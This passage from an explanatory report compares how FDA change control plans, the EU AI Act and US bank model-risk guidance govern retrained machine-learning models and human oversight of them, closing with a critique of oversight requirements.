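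The plan required the new version to meet the original device's minimum standards and to show that it was no more than ten percentage points worse than the first version, but not that it was better. That margin is generous for a device that finds only 41% of cases, because losing ten points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find. In this case, a two-point margin would have given the same result.

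The researchers tested the new version on the same patients used to validate the original. This makes the comparison more precise, but if a company keeps reusing the same patients, a version may eventually pass by luck.

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, 2026, as reported by Eglovitch in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two studies evidently counted different sets of devices, but plans were uncommon in both.

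Dabek and colleagues called the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and said the barriers were still unidentified. Some manufacturers may not intend to retrain. Outsiders can't always see what a plan allows, because only 72% of the plans had all four elements the researchers looked for (the three parts above and a way of notifying users).

Other countries may also introduce such plans. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for agencies that want to do so.

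### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many industries and puts its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that judge people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. The high-risk duties therefore wouldn't apply to the card issuer's fraud model, but they probably would apply to its credit-limit model.

The duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

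The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must complete a conformity assessment before the system goes into use. This is a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation.

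The European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". It is unclear whether this includes pipelines like the issuer's, where each model stays fixed until a newly trained one replaces it. Planned retraining may not need reassessment anyway, because the first assessment covered it.

A bigger gap, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, is that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be. The issuer could write only that it will retrain its credit-limit model every week, or it could add that it will use the same inputs and keep the average limit for each customer group within 5% of the first version's. Both describe the change in advance, but only the second limits how much the model can change. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still developing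 guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

The answer also affects companies that buy their models. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If the issuer bought its credit-limit model and retrained it in a way the seller hadn't planned for, it might have to complete the new assessment itself.

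### What effective oversight requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

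Neither article requires a person to approve every retrained model. But frequent retraining makes oversight harder, because what people know about the model goes out of date. Suppose the issuer's staff have learned that the credit-limit model is unreliable for self-employed customers. The next version may be better for that group and worse for students, and staff who don't know this will check the wrong cases. They need new results for each customer group whenever the model changes noticeably.

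In a pipeline that retrains itself, a stop button also has to pause retraining and release. If staff replace a faulty model with last month's version but leave the scheduler running, the next run may release another faulty model.

If a system continues to learn, Article 15 also requires its provider to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's later inputs. For the issuer, this would mean checking whether customers with low credit limits produce less repayment data for the next model.

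The Act doesn't specify what share of faults an overseer must catch, how much time a review needs, or how a provider should show that its oversight works. A company could name a competent person, give that person a stop button and never test whether the arrangement catches faults. It is still unclear whether this would count as "effective".

### Bank supervisors' guidance on model risk

Banks in the United States have had guidance since 2011 on model risk, the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the best-known version, its letter SR 11-7, and two other federal bank regulators issued the same new guidance. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

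SR 11-7 called for banks to validate a model before use, validate material changes, and review each model at least once a year. Validators were supposed to be independent of the model's developers. This process suited models that changed every few years. With weekly retraining, one annual review covers 52 versions, so validators have to examine the retraining procedure and its tests instead of each version.

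The new guidance gives banks more freedom. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes the guidance as based on materiality, which means the effort should depend on how much harm a model could do. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The guidance therefore can't require a bank to revalidate a model after a set number of retraining runs.

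A bank should compare each model with the last version its validators examined, because weekly changes that are immaterial on their own can add up to a material one. The FDA similarly recommends a comparison with the original device.

The guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models but not generative or agentic AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains. If the issuer were a large American bank, the guidance would apply to its fraud model but not to an agent that rewrote the model's inputs, though the bank could still treat the agent's edits as changes to the fraud model. The regulators plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

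### Who sets the limits and who checks them

| | FDA change plan | EU AI Act | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The manufacturer proposes them and the FDA authorises them | The provider, in its technical documentation | The bank |
| Who checks the limits before use | The FDA | The provider itself for credit scoring, usually an outside body for medical devices | The bank's own validators |
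| Who tests each planned change | The manufacturer | The provider | The bank |
| What triggers a new review | A significant change outside the plan, or one made by a different method | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | A change that the bank considers material |

In all three systems, the developer tests its own retrained models. The systems differ more in whether an outsider first examines the limits on what the developer can change. A company that approves its own limits has a reason to make them wide, because narrow limits mean more reviews. The FDA's approach has the strongest outside check but is also the least flexible, which may be one reason so few manufacturers use it.

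An approved plan can still let a faulty model through if its tests are inadequate. If the issuer's plan had listed refund histories as a new input and specified a test on stored records, the faulty model would have passed and its release would have been within the plan's limits. To catch the fault, the plan would also have needed a comparison with live inputs. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will monitor a device after an update and whether they have a rollback plan.

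### Whether required oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, objects to relying on human oversight at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the requirement then does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the seller blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

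In the experiments, reviewers often missed faults in automated work, which supports the first part of this argument. The second part is harder to test because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected if it couldn't promise human oversight.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires effective oversight, so a powerless or untrained reviewer doesn't satisfy it. A provider also can't use a human reviewer to excuse a bad model, because the Act separately requires accuracy, data quality and risk management. Dropping the oversight requirement wouldn't keep faulty systems out of use, and it might remove the person who could stop them.

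This is a good reply if somebody checks that the oversight works. At present the Act has no agreed measure of effectiveness, and for credit scoring the provider assesses itself, so Green's objection still applies there. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm, with evidence that people can oversee it, and then submit that justification to public review. A company can collect such evidence from its retraining pipeline by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only two of 20, the company shouldn't cite their approval as a safeguard, and a regulator could refuse to let it retrain unattended until other checks catch the rest.
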